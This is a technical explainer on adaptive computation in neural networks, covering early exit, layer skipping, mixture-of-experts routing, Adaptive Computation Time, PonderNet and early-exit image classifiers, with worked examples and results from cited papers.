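# Adaptive Computation in Neural Networks: Layer Skipping and Dynamic Expert Selection

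## What it means to spend computation in proportion to difficulty

Adaptive computation means varying how much work a neural network does from one input to the next. Most networks don't do this. An image classifier runs the same operations on a photograph of a blank wall as on one of a crowded street, and a language model uses as many layers to predict "Francisco" after "San" as to predict the answer to a sum. An adaptive network does less work on inputs that need less, by stopping partway, skipping some layers, repeating a group of layers fewer times, or running fewer of its parallel parts.

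Conditional computation is the broader term for running only part of a network, with the input determining which part. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, wanted to use it to train much larger models with the same amount of computation, since no example would have to use every parameter. The amount of computation need not vary between inputs, and in mixture-of-experts layers, the most common conditional design today, it usually does not.

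An adaptive network can fall short by giving extra computation to inputs that don't benefit from it, or by doing less arithmetic without running any faster.

### A token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and a stack of layers then revises that vector one layer at a time.

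Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information passes between tokens. From every token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others and mixes their values in proportion to the match:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a model that generates text, a mask hides later tokens, so each position uses only itself and earlier positions. The second part is a feed-forward network, which applies two matrix multiplications, with a simple non-linear function between them, to each position separately.

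A residual connection carries the vector around these parts and adds their output to it. With F standing for everything a layer calculates, the vector h changes as follows:

h_next = h + F(h)

A layer therefore adds a correction to the vector rather than building a new one. If the layer is skipped, h_next equals h, and the following layer still receives a vector of the right size. *Conditional computation in neural networks*, a tutorial by Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), describes the choice of whether to run a layer as a switch that passes on either the layer's result or its unchanged input.

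After the last layer, a matrix and a softmax convert the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vector has the same length at every depth, so an engineer can apply this final step at layer 16 as well as at layer 32. Predicting from a middle layer is called early exit.

### Reading a prompt, writing a reply

A language model first processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. During decoding, the phase that follows, it generates the reply one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

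During decoding, each new token must attend to every earlier one. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens' keys and values at each step, the system stores them for every layer in a KV cache. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) calculate that for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each token takes up 128 KiB and a 4,096-token prompt takes up 512 MiB. Since every layer keeps its own entries, a token that stops at layer 16 leaves none for the layers above, and early-exit language models need some way to fill in the missing entries.

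The two phases also run into different limits. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications that keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. In decoding, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory at every step, and for a single sequence it uses them on only one token before fetching them again, which leaves the arithmetic units idle (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Operators therefore decode many sequences in a batch, so that each read of the weights serves them all. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Llama-2-70B in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*. A decoding step took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47, so processing nearly three times as many tokens took only about a tenth longer. Where that holds, skipping the arithmetic for a few tokens saves very little time unless the chip can also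 leave some weights unread.

### Mixture-of-experts layers, and why the usual kind is not adaptive

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small learned part, the router, that picks among them for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, give the output as a weighted sum over n experts:

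y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the input x, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router assigns to it. The layer saves computation by skipping experts whose weight is zero. In top-k routing, the router scores all experts, keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to minus infinity and applies a softmax, which turns those into zero weights. In a transformer, the residual connection then adds y to x as usual.

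Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they can grow in size without a proportionate increase in computation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them for each token, with 8 of 384 routed experts running in each mixture-of-experts layer.

But k is a constant. Take a layer with four experts and k = 2, and suppose the router gives one token the probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and another token 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. For the first token a single expert has nearly all the weight; for the second the router hardly distinguishes between the four. Both tokens run two experts. After the layer rescales the two surviving weights to sum to one, they are about 0.95 and 0.05 for the first token, 0.52 and 0.48 for the second, and the bill is identical. Top-k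 routing settles which experts run and never how many, so it is conditional and not adaptive. Shazeer and colleagues treated this as a convenience: earlier work needed an extra training penalty to control how many parts each example switched on, and a fixed k made that penalty unnecessary. (A token late in a long text does cost more than an early one, since it attends to more predecessors, but that extra cost follows position and has nothing to do with difficulty.)

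In a 2025 talk, *Adaptive and Efficient Computation in Deep Neural Networks*, Szatkowski argues against using the same number of experts for every input. In models trained to have few active neurons, the number of active neurons varied considerably between inputs, and a fixed number of experts fitted them badly.

Any router, fixed or flexible, can also overuse a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that theirs tended to give large weights to the same few, which then trained faster and were selected even more. The other experts hardly learn, because an expert receives no training signal from a token it does not process. Uneven loads also slow the hardware. If each of b tokens goes to k of a layer's n experts, each expert receives kb/n tokens on average, and when the experts sit on different chips, all the chips wait for the busiest one. Keeping the spread even is called load balancing.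 Shazeer and colleagues did it with a penalty proportional to the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the experts' total weights over a batch, plus a second penalty on uneven numbers of examples per expert. Load balancing does not make computation follow difficulty, because a perfectly balanced layer can still use the same amount of computation on every token.

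### What can vary

Scardapane and colleagues classify adaptive networks by whether they process fewer input tokens, use less of their width or run fewer layers. Most designs for language models vary one or more of four quantities.

| What varies | What happens to a token | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers (early exit) | It runs layers 1 to e out of L, then yields a prediction | e/L of the full stack |
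| Which layers (layer skipping) | It runs m chosen layers, in order, and bypasses the rest | m/L of the full stack |
| Number of repeats (looped transformer) | It passes r times through one group of layers with the same weights | Grows with r |
| Number of experts | It runs k experts in a layer, with k different from token to token | Expert work grows with k |

Designs in the input category choose which tokens a given layer processes. This is equivalent to layer skipping, since a token that a layer doesn't process skips that layer. Some models combine these designs. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes looped models that add routing for each token, so that only the difficult tokens pass through the loop again.

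The term "adaptive computation" is often also applied to two other ways of using more computation on hard problems. A reasoning model writes a longer chain of thought before it answers, and a routing service sends hard queries to a larger model. *Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey, groups both with adaptivity at the level of layers and tokens, which is reasonable for budgeting computation, but the mechanisms differ. A longer chain of thought adds tokens, each of which makes an ordinary full pass through the network and leaves its own entries in the KV cache. A routing service chooses between separate networks, often once for the whole query. Varying layers or experts changes the work inside a single pass for a single token, and this isn't visible in the output.

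### What "difficulty" could mean

Papers on adaptive computation say that models should spend less computation on easy inputs and more on hard ones, often without saying what makes an input hard. At least three meanings of "hard" are in use, and they can rank the same tokens differently.

The most common measure of difficulty is the model's own uncertainty. An early-exit network can stop once its highest predicted probability passes a threshold, or once the entropy of its prediction, −Σ p log p, falls below a set value. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it doesn't separate uncertainty that more computation would reduce from uncertainty that it wouldn't. After "the coin came up", a good model gives heads and tails similar probabilities, and another hundred layers wouldn't change that. Szatkowski makes a similar point about classifiers: some images are misclassified at every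 depth, so the network would save computation by stopping on them at once, yet a perfectly calibrated classifier would have low confidence and run to the end.

Some routers use a different kind of uncertainty, about which experts suit a token. In *ProbMoE* (2026), this uncertainty sets the number of experts, and rarer tokens get more of them. Legal text used the most experts, translation fewer, and GSM, a set of grade-school maths problems, the fewest. *ProbMoE* interprets these differences as a response to difficulty. That is hard to reconcile with the second meaning of difficulty, the number of steps an algorithm needs, because GSM problems require multi-step arithmetic.

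Counting the steps in a task gives a measure of difficulty before anyone trains a model. Adding two 20-digit numbers by hand takes more carrying than adding two 2-digit numbers, and a researcher can generate as many examples of each length as an experiment needs. Ordinary prose has no comparable step count. A network may also do in parallel what a person does in sequence, or it may have memorised the answer.

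The third meaning, the loss that more computation removes, is the most useful for setting a budget. A language model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss after layer 16 minus the loss after layer 32 is the amount that the upper sixteen layers removed. For the coin, this difference is about zero. It can be negative, because the accuracy of some networks on easy samples falls with depth, an effect that Scardapane and colleagues call overthinking. Calculating the difference requires running all the layers and knowing the actual next token, so a working system has to predict it from something that takes less computation.

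Average loss can easily be mistaken for a measure of how much computation a token needs. *SkipDecode* (Del Corro, Del Giorno and colleagues, 2023) found that the average loss of a small model, OPT-350m, falls along a text as context accumulates. It therefore gave later tokens fewer layers, on a fixed schedule, and reported speedups of two to five times with little drop in quality on three text-generation tasks. But this loss is measured after the full network has run, so it doesn't show how much the upper layers contributed at each position. The schedule also depends only on position, so an awkward name near the end of a text gets no more layers than a full stop would in the same place.

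### Why a yes-or-no decision is hard to learn

Training adjusts each weight of a network according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This does not work for a gate that is either open or shut. If a layer runs whenever the router's score is above zero, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 changes neither the output nor the loss. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so the router learns nothing. Bengio and colleagues described this problem in 2013 and compared ways around it. Four remedies are now common.

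**Soft weighting** scales a block's output instead of deciding whether to run the block. The layer computes h + gF(h), with g anywhere between 0 and 1, so the gradient can pass through g. However, F has to run whenever g is above zero. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, trained transformers of this kind with a separate g for each layer and token. These were 30.8% slower than the plain model because they ran every block as well as the gates. Varying g across inputs also added little. In the smaller models, one fixed value per layer kept 98.7% of the advantage that the learned gates had over a single average for the whole network.

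Mixture-of-experts layers compromise by making a hard choice of experts and giving each chosen expert a soft weight. Raising a chosen expert's weight changes the output slightly, so the router gets a gradient through that weight. When only one expert is chosen (k = 1), rescaling the weights to sum to one would set its weight to 1 whatever its score, which would remove this gradient. *MASKerade* (2026) therefore keeps the original softmax probability in that case.

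**Straight-through estimation** uses the gate's hard 0 or 1 when the network runs but treats the gate as a smooth function when computing gradients. Bengio and colleagues, who credit the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, note that the resulting gradient is biased, though it has the right sign for a single layer of gates. The Gumbel-softmax trick refines this method. It adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, then computes the gradient as if the choice had been made with a softmax. A temperature setting controls how closely the softmax approximates the hard choice.

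**Reinforcement learning** treats the gate's decision as an action and the loss as a penalty. The gate opens (h = 1) with probability p and otherwise stays closed (h = 0). The method then uses the resulting loss L to estimate the gradient for the gate's score as (h − p)L. Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average. Individual estimates are noisy, but subtracting a typical loss from L reduces the noise. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) applied this method to whole networks.

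Setting a confidence threshold after training avoids the gradient problem because the decision to stop is left out of training. An engineer attaches classifiers at several depths, trains them all on the sum of their losses, and then picks the confidence level at which the network may stop. The method is simple, and adjusting the threshold lets the same network use more or less computation. The drawback is that the network isn't trained with the stopping rule it will later use.

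The 2013 experiment used a network with 2,000 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, with gates trained so that each unit was on for about 10% of examples. Test error was 1.39% with straight-through gates, 1.60% with a plain gate without noise, and 1.89% with reinforcement-style gates. The experiment was too small to rank the methods reliably. Because the 10% was an average, the number of active units could vary from image to image, which later top-k routing did not allow.

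### A saving in arithmetic and a saving in time

Suppose 60% of tokens exit a 32-layer model after layer 16 and the other 40% pass through all 32 layers. The mean depth is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 32 = 22.4 layers, 30% less than the full depth. When the chip decodes a single sequence, it reads the upper layers' weights only for tokens that use them, so decoding time also falls by about 30%.

*An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule under which a batch may exit only when every sequence in it is ready. Each decoding step therefore lasts until the token that needs the most layers has finished. If a batch has eight sequences and each token independently has a 0.6 probability of stopping at layer 16, all eight stop there with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

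| Sequences decoded together | Steps in which all stop at layer 16 | Mean layers per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22.4 | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 26.2 | 18% |
| 4 | 13% | 29.9 | 6.5% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 31.7 | 0.8% |

The exit decisions for individual tokens are the same in every row. The calculation assumes that tokens stop independently, that the system never regroups the batch, that all layers take equally long, and that checking for an exit takes no time. Independence matters a good deal, because if the eight sequences always stopped at the same layer, the batch would recover the full 30%.

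Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that real batches exit together more often than the formula predicts, but still too rarely to be useful. They ran a 40-layer Llama-2-13B, with an exit after layer 15, on up to 64 sequences at once. About half the tokens exited when each sequence was decoded alone, but only 0.1% to 0.5% did when every sequence in the batch had to agree. If exits were independent, the figure would be about one in 10¹⁹ for a full batch, so either exits cluster or the batches had shrunk as requests finished. Letting the majority decide produced many more exits, but it forced out tokens that were not ready. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, was then 3.2%, compared with 21.6% for the same early-exit model decoding each request alone.

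Letting each token exit individually does not help much either, because the chip must still read the upper layers' weights for the tokens that remain. When artificial exits released 90% of tokens a quarter of the way through Llama-2-70B's layers, skipping the upper layers for those tokens gained at most 7%.

Giving up the assumption about regrouping does help. Liu and colleagues set aside the tokens that need more depth and run the upper layers for all of them together once every few steps. Their system also lets a waiting sequence continue from a provisional guess, which the next deep pass checks. With the same artificial exits and 40% of guesses correct, it decoded 2.2 times as fast as the ordinary model. For looped models, *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) proposes immediately filling a finished sequence's slot with a new sequence, which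 works because sequences at different depths use the same weights. *SkipDecode* more crudely fixes one exit depth for the whole batch at each position, so no sequence has to wait, but the depth ignores what the tokens are.

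## Adaptive Computation Time: a recurrent network that learns when to stop

*SkipDecode* fixes each token's depth in advance, and methods that stop at a confidence threshold don't train the stopping rule. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016), published a year before the transformer, trained the stopping rule together with the rest of the network. The method (ACT) stops at a hard threshold, but it gives each step a soft weight, and the gradient passes through these weights.

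A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state, a vector of fixed size, from each item to the next. Normally it updates the state once per item. With ACT, it can update the state several times on the same item, using the same parameters each time, before producing an output and moving on. A binary flag in the input marks the first update on each item, which distinguishes a repeated update from the arrival of a new, identical item.

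### The stopping rule

After the n-th update on an item, a halting unit turns the state sₙ into a number between 0 and 1:

hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the network learns W and b during training. The network adds up these halting outputs and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves used ε = 0.01. Without this margin, the network would need at least two updates for every item, because σ never reaches 1.

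ACT weights each step before the last by its halting output. The last step's weight is the remainder R, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier halting outputs, so the weights add up to one. Graves calls these weights halting probabilities, although ACT does no random sampling. ACT uses them to average the N states and the N outputs, then emits the average output and carries the average state to the next item.

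Suppose the halting outputs are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Step | Halting output | Running total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so N = 3 and R = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Any third halting output of 0.19 or more would have given the same N and R, because it would have brought the total to at least 0.99.

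Averaging states makes sense only if a point midway between two states is also a usable state. Graves assumed this roughly holds, and expected the weight to concentrate on a single step as training converged.

Without a charge for computation, such a network tends to run for as long as it can. ACT therefore adds a ponder cost, N + R for each item, to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + τ × (sum of N + R over all items)

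In the example the ponder cost is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The coefficient τ sets the price of a step.

### Why the step count gives no useful gradient

N is a whole number, so it has the same flat gradient as a yes-or-no gate. Graves treats N as a constant, so the gradient of the ponder cost comes only from R. If the first halting output rises from 0.30 to 0.31, N is still 3, but R shrinks and the ponder cost falls from 3.20 to 3.19.

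If the first output keeps rising while the second stays at 0.5, the cost falls gradually to 3.011 when the first output reaches 0.489. At 0.49, the total reaches 0.99 after two steps, so N falls to 2, R becomes 0.51, and the cost drops abruptly to 2.51. The network saves a whole update at this point, but the gradient doesn't reflect the drop, so training can only push R down and reach it by accident.

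For any step n before the last, Graves derives the gradient of the total loss with respect to hₙ, writing L for the prediction loss:

∂L/∂y · (yₙ − y_N) + ∂L/∂s · (sₙ − s_N) − τ

The first two terms estimate how the prediction loss would change if some weight moved from the last step to step n. The third is a constant that favours stopping earlier. A late step keeps its weight only if it improves the prediction by more than τ, so the network's behaviour depends on how τ compares with the typical size of those improvements. That size varies from task to task, and prediction loss and computation have no common unit. If τ is too high, the network stops after one update and ACT has no effect. Graves had no rule for choosing τ and searched a grid, training 20 networks at each value.

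Penalizing the expected number of steps, which has a smooth gradient, turned out worse. Graves found that networks trained this way set the first halting output just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and stopped many steps later. The expected count stayed close to one even though the network ran for many steps. The final step had a tiny weight, but its vectors were so large that they dominated the average.

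### Where the extra steps went

Graves tested ACT on four synthetic tasks and on text, comparing it with the same network limited to one update per item. In the parity task, the network receives a single vector of 64 elements, of which between 1 and 64 are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and must output whether the number of 1s is odd. With one update, the error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and τ at 0.03 or below, the mean error was under 5%. At intermediate values of τ, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of non-zero elements.

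The logic task packs up to ten logic gates into each vector, and the network has to apply them in order. ACT cut the share of sequences with any mistake from about 20% to almost zero for τ up to 0.01. The number of steps rose consistently with the number of gates only for vectors with five or more gates. Some networks took more than ten steps on a single gate, the easiest input in the task.

The number of steps matched difficulty most closely on the addition task. The network reads up to five numbers of one to five digits each and outputs the running sum. ACT solved the task at every value of τ tested, and the most efficient networks used about one extra step per extra digit, as an efficient method of long addition should.

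The results on sorting were less favourable. Graves chose this task partly because, unlike the others, it does not compress a sequence into one vector. The network reads 2 to 15 random numbers one at a time and then outputs their order. Error fell from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. They took most of the extra steps near the end of the input, when nearly all the numbers were available to compare.

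Networks with 1,500 memory cells were also trained to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. ACT made little difference to the error at any τ, and the networks took far fewer extra steps than on the synthetic tasks. They took these steps at spaces between words, and took more at commas and full stops. Uncertainty about the next character can't explain the extra steps at commas, since a space almost always follows. Graves suggests that the network was preparing its predictions for the next word or clause.

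The text also contained markup with long, unpredictable ID numbers. The network's uncertainty was high there, but it did not take more steps, which is the right behaviour by the reasoning in the coin example. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of plotted passages, and allocating steps sensibly does not justify the extra computation if the error stays the same.

### The fixed-repeat baseline

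Graves compared ACT with a network that made one update per item, so ACT both computed more and varied the amount of computation. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) separated these two differences in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* by using a baseline that repeats every item a fixed number of times. The baseline has the same binary flag as ACT but uses the final state instead of a weighted average. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

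| Network | Parity: mean updates | Parity: training steps | Addition: mean updates | Addition: training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 1 | not solved | 1 | not solved |
| ACT, τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | not solved | 1.01 | not solved |
| ACT, τ = 0.01 | 1.81 | 53,000 | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.005 | 2.03 | 356,000 | 6.74 | 988,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.001 | 2.04 | 55,000 | 11.91 | not solved |
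| Fixed, 2 updates | 2 | 22,000 | 2 | not solved |
| Fixed, 3 updates | 3 | 49,000 | 3 | 997,000 |
| Fixed, 5 updates | 5 | 27,000 | 5 | 514,000 |
| Fixed, 8 updates | 8 | 26,000 | 8 | 576,000 |

On addition, three fixed updates were enough, while ACT needed at least five on average. On parity, ACT's lowest average was 1.81 updates, slightly below the fixed network's 2, but training took more than twice as long. Changing τ can also affect ACT's training time erratically. On parity, halving τ from 0.01 to 0.005 made training nearly seven times longer, and reducing it further brought the time back down.

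On these two tasks, the gain came from extra computation, and little or none of it came from varying the number of steps. Two updates were enough for parity vectors with one non-zero element and for those with 64, which undercuts the idea that each additional element needs additional steps. The network presumably handles many elements in parallel. The baseline's number of repeats needs tuning for each task, as τ does, and Fojo and colleagues did not test the baseline on sorting, where the number of steps varied most from one item to the next.

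### Universal Transformer: halting at each position

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied ACT to the transformer. The model is an early looped transformer that applies a single layer repeatedly, and each position has its own halting probabilities. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged, and other positions can still attend to it.

On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short stories, the average number of steps rose with the number of facts needed for the answer, from 2.3 for one fact to 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. When one model learned all 20 kinds from the larger training set, the best of ten runs had an error of 0.29% with halting and 0.47% with a fixed number of steps. The mean error over the ten halting runs was 1.12%, so this difference is well within the variation between runs.

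A better test used LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read the earlier sentences. The halting model averaged 8.2 steps, while the best fixed model used 6, so Dehghani and colleagues also trained fixed models with 8 and 9 steps, the control that Graves's experiments lacked. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better.

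| Model | Ordinary passages | LAMBADA test passages | Accuracy on the test passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 6 steps | 131 | 319 | 17% |
| Fixed, 8 steps | 129 | 202 | 18% |
| Fixed, 9 steps | 129 | 239 | 17% |
| Halting, 8.2 steps on average | 130 | 142 | 19% |

Halting lowered perplexity on the difficult passages more than any fixed number of steps did, but it barely changed accuracy and did not help on ordinary passages. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting acts as a regulariser, meaning that it improves training by constraining it, which is a different benefit from saving computation. Halting made English–German translation slightly worse.

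The model did not save much time either. The code printed in the paper applies the whole layer to every position at every step until the last position halts, so a position that halts early still uses as much computation as the slowest one.

Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, found another problem with training ACT on hard Sudoku puzzles. Graves had started the halting unit's bias at 1 to keep the network from running too long early in training. Each halting output then begins near 0.73, and the network stops after one or two steps. Even with a neutral starting bias of 0, which gives two steps, only four of ten runs learned to run for enough steps to solve a fair share of the puzzles. All ten had the extra memory tokens that the model needs for this task, without which it always failed. With a starting bias of −3, the network begins at its full 18 steps and learns to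 stop sooner, and all nine runs with 8 to 32 memory tokens solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles.

Sapunov also had to introduce the ponder cost gradually. With the full penalty from the start, one run collapsed to 3.7 steps and 3.8% accuracy. Phasing it in over 20,000 training steps kept accuracy at 57% with about a third fewer ponder steps than training without a penalty. The same model at a fixed 18 steps averaged 53%, but its three runs ranged from 45% to 63%, whereas the ACT runs stayed within about a point of one another. Sapunov credits ACT's averaging of states across steps, which evens out differences between runs. Varying the depth can't explain the consistency, because the unpenalised ACT runs used nearly all 18 steps.

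### PonderNet: a probability for every stopping time

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the repeated step and changed what the halting output means. Their λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n given that the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

With outputs of 0.3 and 0.5 and a limit of three steps, the network stops at the first step with probability 0.3, at the second with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and at the third with the remaining probability of 0.35. The expected number of steps is 0.3 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.35 = 2.05. If the first output rises to 0.31, the expected number falls to 2.035, so the expected step count now has an exact gradient.

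The loss has two parts:

L = Σ pₙ · loss(y, ŷₙ) + β · KL(p ‖ p_G)

Here ŷₙ is the prediction after step n and y is the correct answer. ACT averages the predictions and scores the average once, while PonderNet scores each prediction separately and averages the scores. Each PonderNet prediction has to be good on its own because the network may stop at that step and output it. At test time, a random draw after each step stops the network with probability λₙ, and when the network stops, it outputs its current prediction.

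The second part, KL(p ‖ p_G) = Σ pₙ log(pₙ / p_G(n)), replaces the ponder cost. It measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a geometric prior, p_G(n) = λ_p(1 − λ_p)ⁿ⁻¹, cut off at the maximum number of steps. The prior has a mean of about 1/λ_p, so λ_p can be set by guessing the number of steps needed (λ_p = 0.1 for about ten steps), which is easier than choosing τ. The prior also keeps some probability on every step, so training continues to try different depths.

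PonderNet scales poorly when a network contains several halting parts. ACT passes a single average from one part to the next, but PonderNet would need to score every combination of stopping times, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Banino and colleagues also suggest making one stopping decision for the whole input, rather than one for each item as ACT does, because attention can process inputs of varying length as a whole.

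The PonderNet paper reused Graves's parity task, with up to 20 steps, ten random seeds per setting and β = 0.01. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. ACT solved the task for only a few values of τ and varied widely between seeds, whereas PonderNet failed only at λ_p = 0.9, a prior of roughly one step. With a prior of ten steps, PonderNet used about three. That is still more than the two fixed updates Fojo and colleagues used to solve the 64-element version.

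The extrapolation test used vectors of 96 elements. The networks were trained on vectors with 1 to 48 non-zero elements and tested on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT was at chance. PonderNet's average also rose to five steps, almost twice its average on the standard task. Of the parity results, this one best supports the idea that computation increases with difficulty, but the comparison did not include a network with a fixed number of repeats.

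A fixed or random number of steps might have produced some of PonderNet's extrapolation. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60. When the number of loops always equalled the number of digits, some runs extrapolated far and others failed almost at once. Adding or subtracting a random number of loops, up to five, during training made the results much more consistent across runs and raised typical accuracy. PonderNet's loss also trains the network at many depths, so part of its extrapolation may come from that rather than from well-chosen stopping times.

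### The two losses in a language model

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, compared the two kinds of loss directly. They trained looped models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters with up to eight repeats per token. Both versions computed halting probabilities as PonderNet does and had the same geometric prior, but one scored a blend of all the states, as ACT does, and the other scored each state separately.

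The models that learned from the blend predicted an average of fewer than four repeats, but they ran 7.6 to 7.9 repeats under a rule that stops a token once its halting probabilities add up to 90%. The two numbers can differ this much because a token with 18% of its probability on the eighth repeat must run all eight, even if its mean is 3.7. Stopping sooner did not help, because no single state had learned to produce a prediction alone. Reading only the final state made the loss worse by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte of text, which is most of the difference between the smallest and largest models.

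Scoring each state removed that penalty but did not by itself make tokens stop early. At β = 0.01, the value Banino and colleagues used, tokens still ran more than six repeats under a very lenient stopping rule. This happened because the loss weights each repeat by its own stopping probability. Repeats that the halting unit rarely selects get little training and remain poor, so the unit does not learn to select them. A prior ten times stronger broke this cycle, and tokens then stopped after about three repeats. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) favours a uniform prior instead, on the grounds that a geometric one gives the later repeats too little training.

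Wu and colleagues then kept the 140-million-parameter model's stopping times but randomly assigned them to tokens. Loss rose by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the model's advantage over a baseline that used the same number of repeats for every token. The rest of the advantage came from the model's good performance at shallow depths, regardless of which tokens stopped there. The baseline had seldom trained with so few repeats. When the researchers retrained it at shallower depths, the model's advantage shrank to about a third of its original size, and most of what remained came from which tokens got the extra repeats.

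## Image classifiers that exit early or skip layers

Looped models run the same layers repeatedly, so a token that stops early skips only further passes through layers it has already used. Most image classifiers have different weights in each layer, and each layer learns to process the output of the previous one, so one might expect the network to fail if a layer is removed.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted individual blocks from a trained network with 54 residual blocks, without retraining it. Each block is a few convolutions (small filters that slide over the image) with a residual connection around them. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference to accuracy, though deleting one of the few blocks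 that reduce the image's resolution lowered it modestly. In VGG, an older design without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

The residual connection explains the contrast. After three blocks, the network's state is

h₃ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + F₃(h₂)

Removing block 2 drops one term from the sum, so block 3 receives h₁ instead of h₂. The two differ only by the correction that block 2 adds. VGG computes F₃(F₂(F₁(h₀))), so removing its second layer gives the third an input unlike any it received in training. Veit and colleagues describe this in terms of paths. Data can go through or around each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them.

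Removing more blocks increases the error. With ten random blocks removed, the error was around 20%, compared with about 7% for intact networks of that size. But this experiment removed the same blocks for every image, while an adaptive network can choose different ones for each.

### Exits with a confidence threshold

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) attached small classifiers partway through three existing networks and trained all the classifiers together. An image exits at the first classifier whose prediction has entropy below a set threshold. The table gives the results on a GPU.

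| Network and task | Accuracy without exits | Accuracy with exits | Images that left early | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.3% | 94% | 1.58 → 0.34 ms |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.4% | 79.2% | 91% | 3.15 → 1.30 ms |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 55% | 70.9 → 37.2 ms |

These times were measured while processing one image at a time. Teerapittayanon and colleagues note that larger batches reduce the benefit, as they do in text generation. The ResNet baseline is also weak, since other groups reached over 93% on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet. Results are generally hard to compare across papers because, as *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) notes, early-exit research lacks a standard experimental protocol.

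An early classifier can also harm the layers after it. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) added one intermediate classifier to a ResNet and weighted its loss equally with that of the final classifier. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, with larger drops when the added classifier was nearer the input. They attribute this to the first blocks learning features that are useful for the early classifier and discarding detail that later blocks need. Early classifiers are also inaccurate because the first blocks of an ordinary network detect fine local patterns, whereas identifying an object requires a coarser view of the whole image.

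The Multi-Scale Dense Network addresses both problems. It keeps features at several resolutions at every depth, and its classifiers use only the coarsest ones. Each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, so a later layer can recover detail that an intermediate one has discarded.

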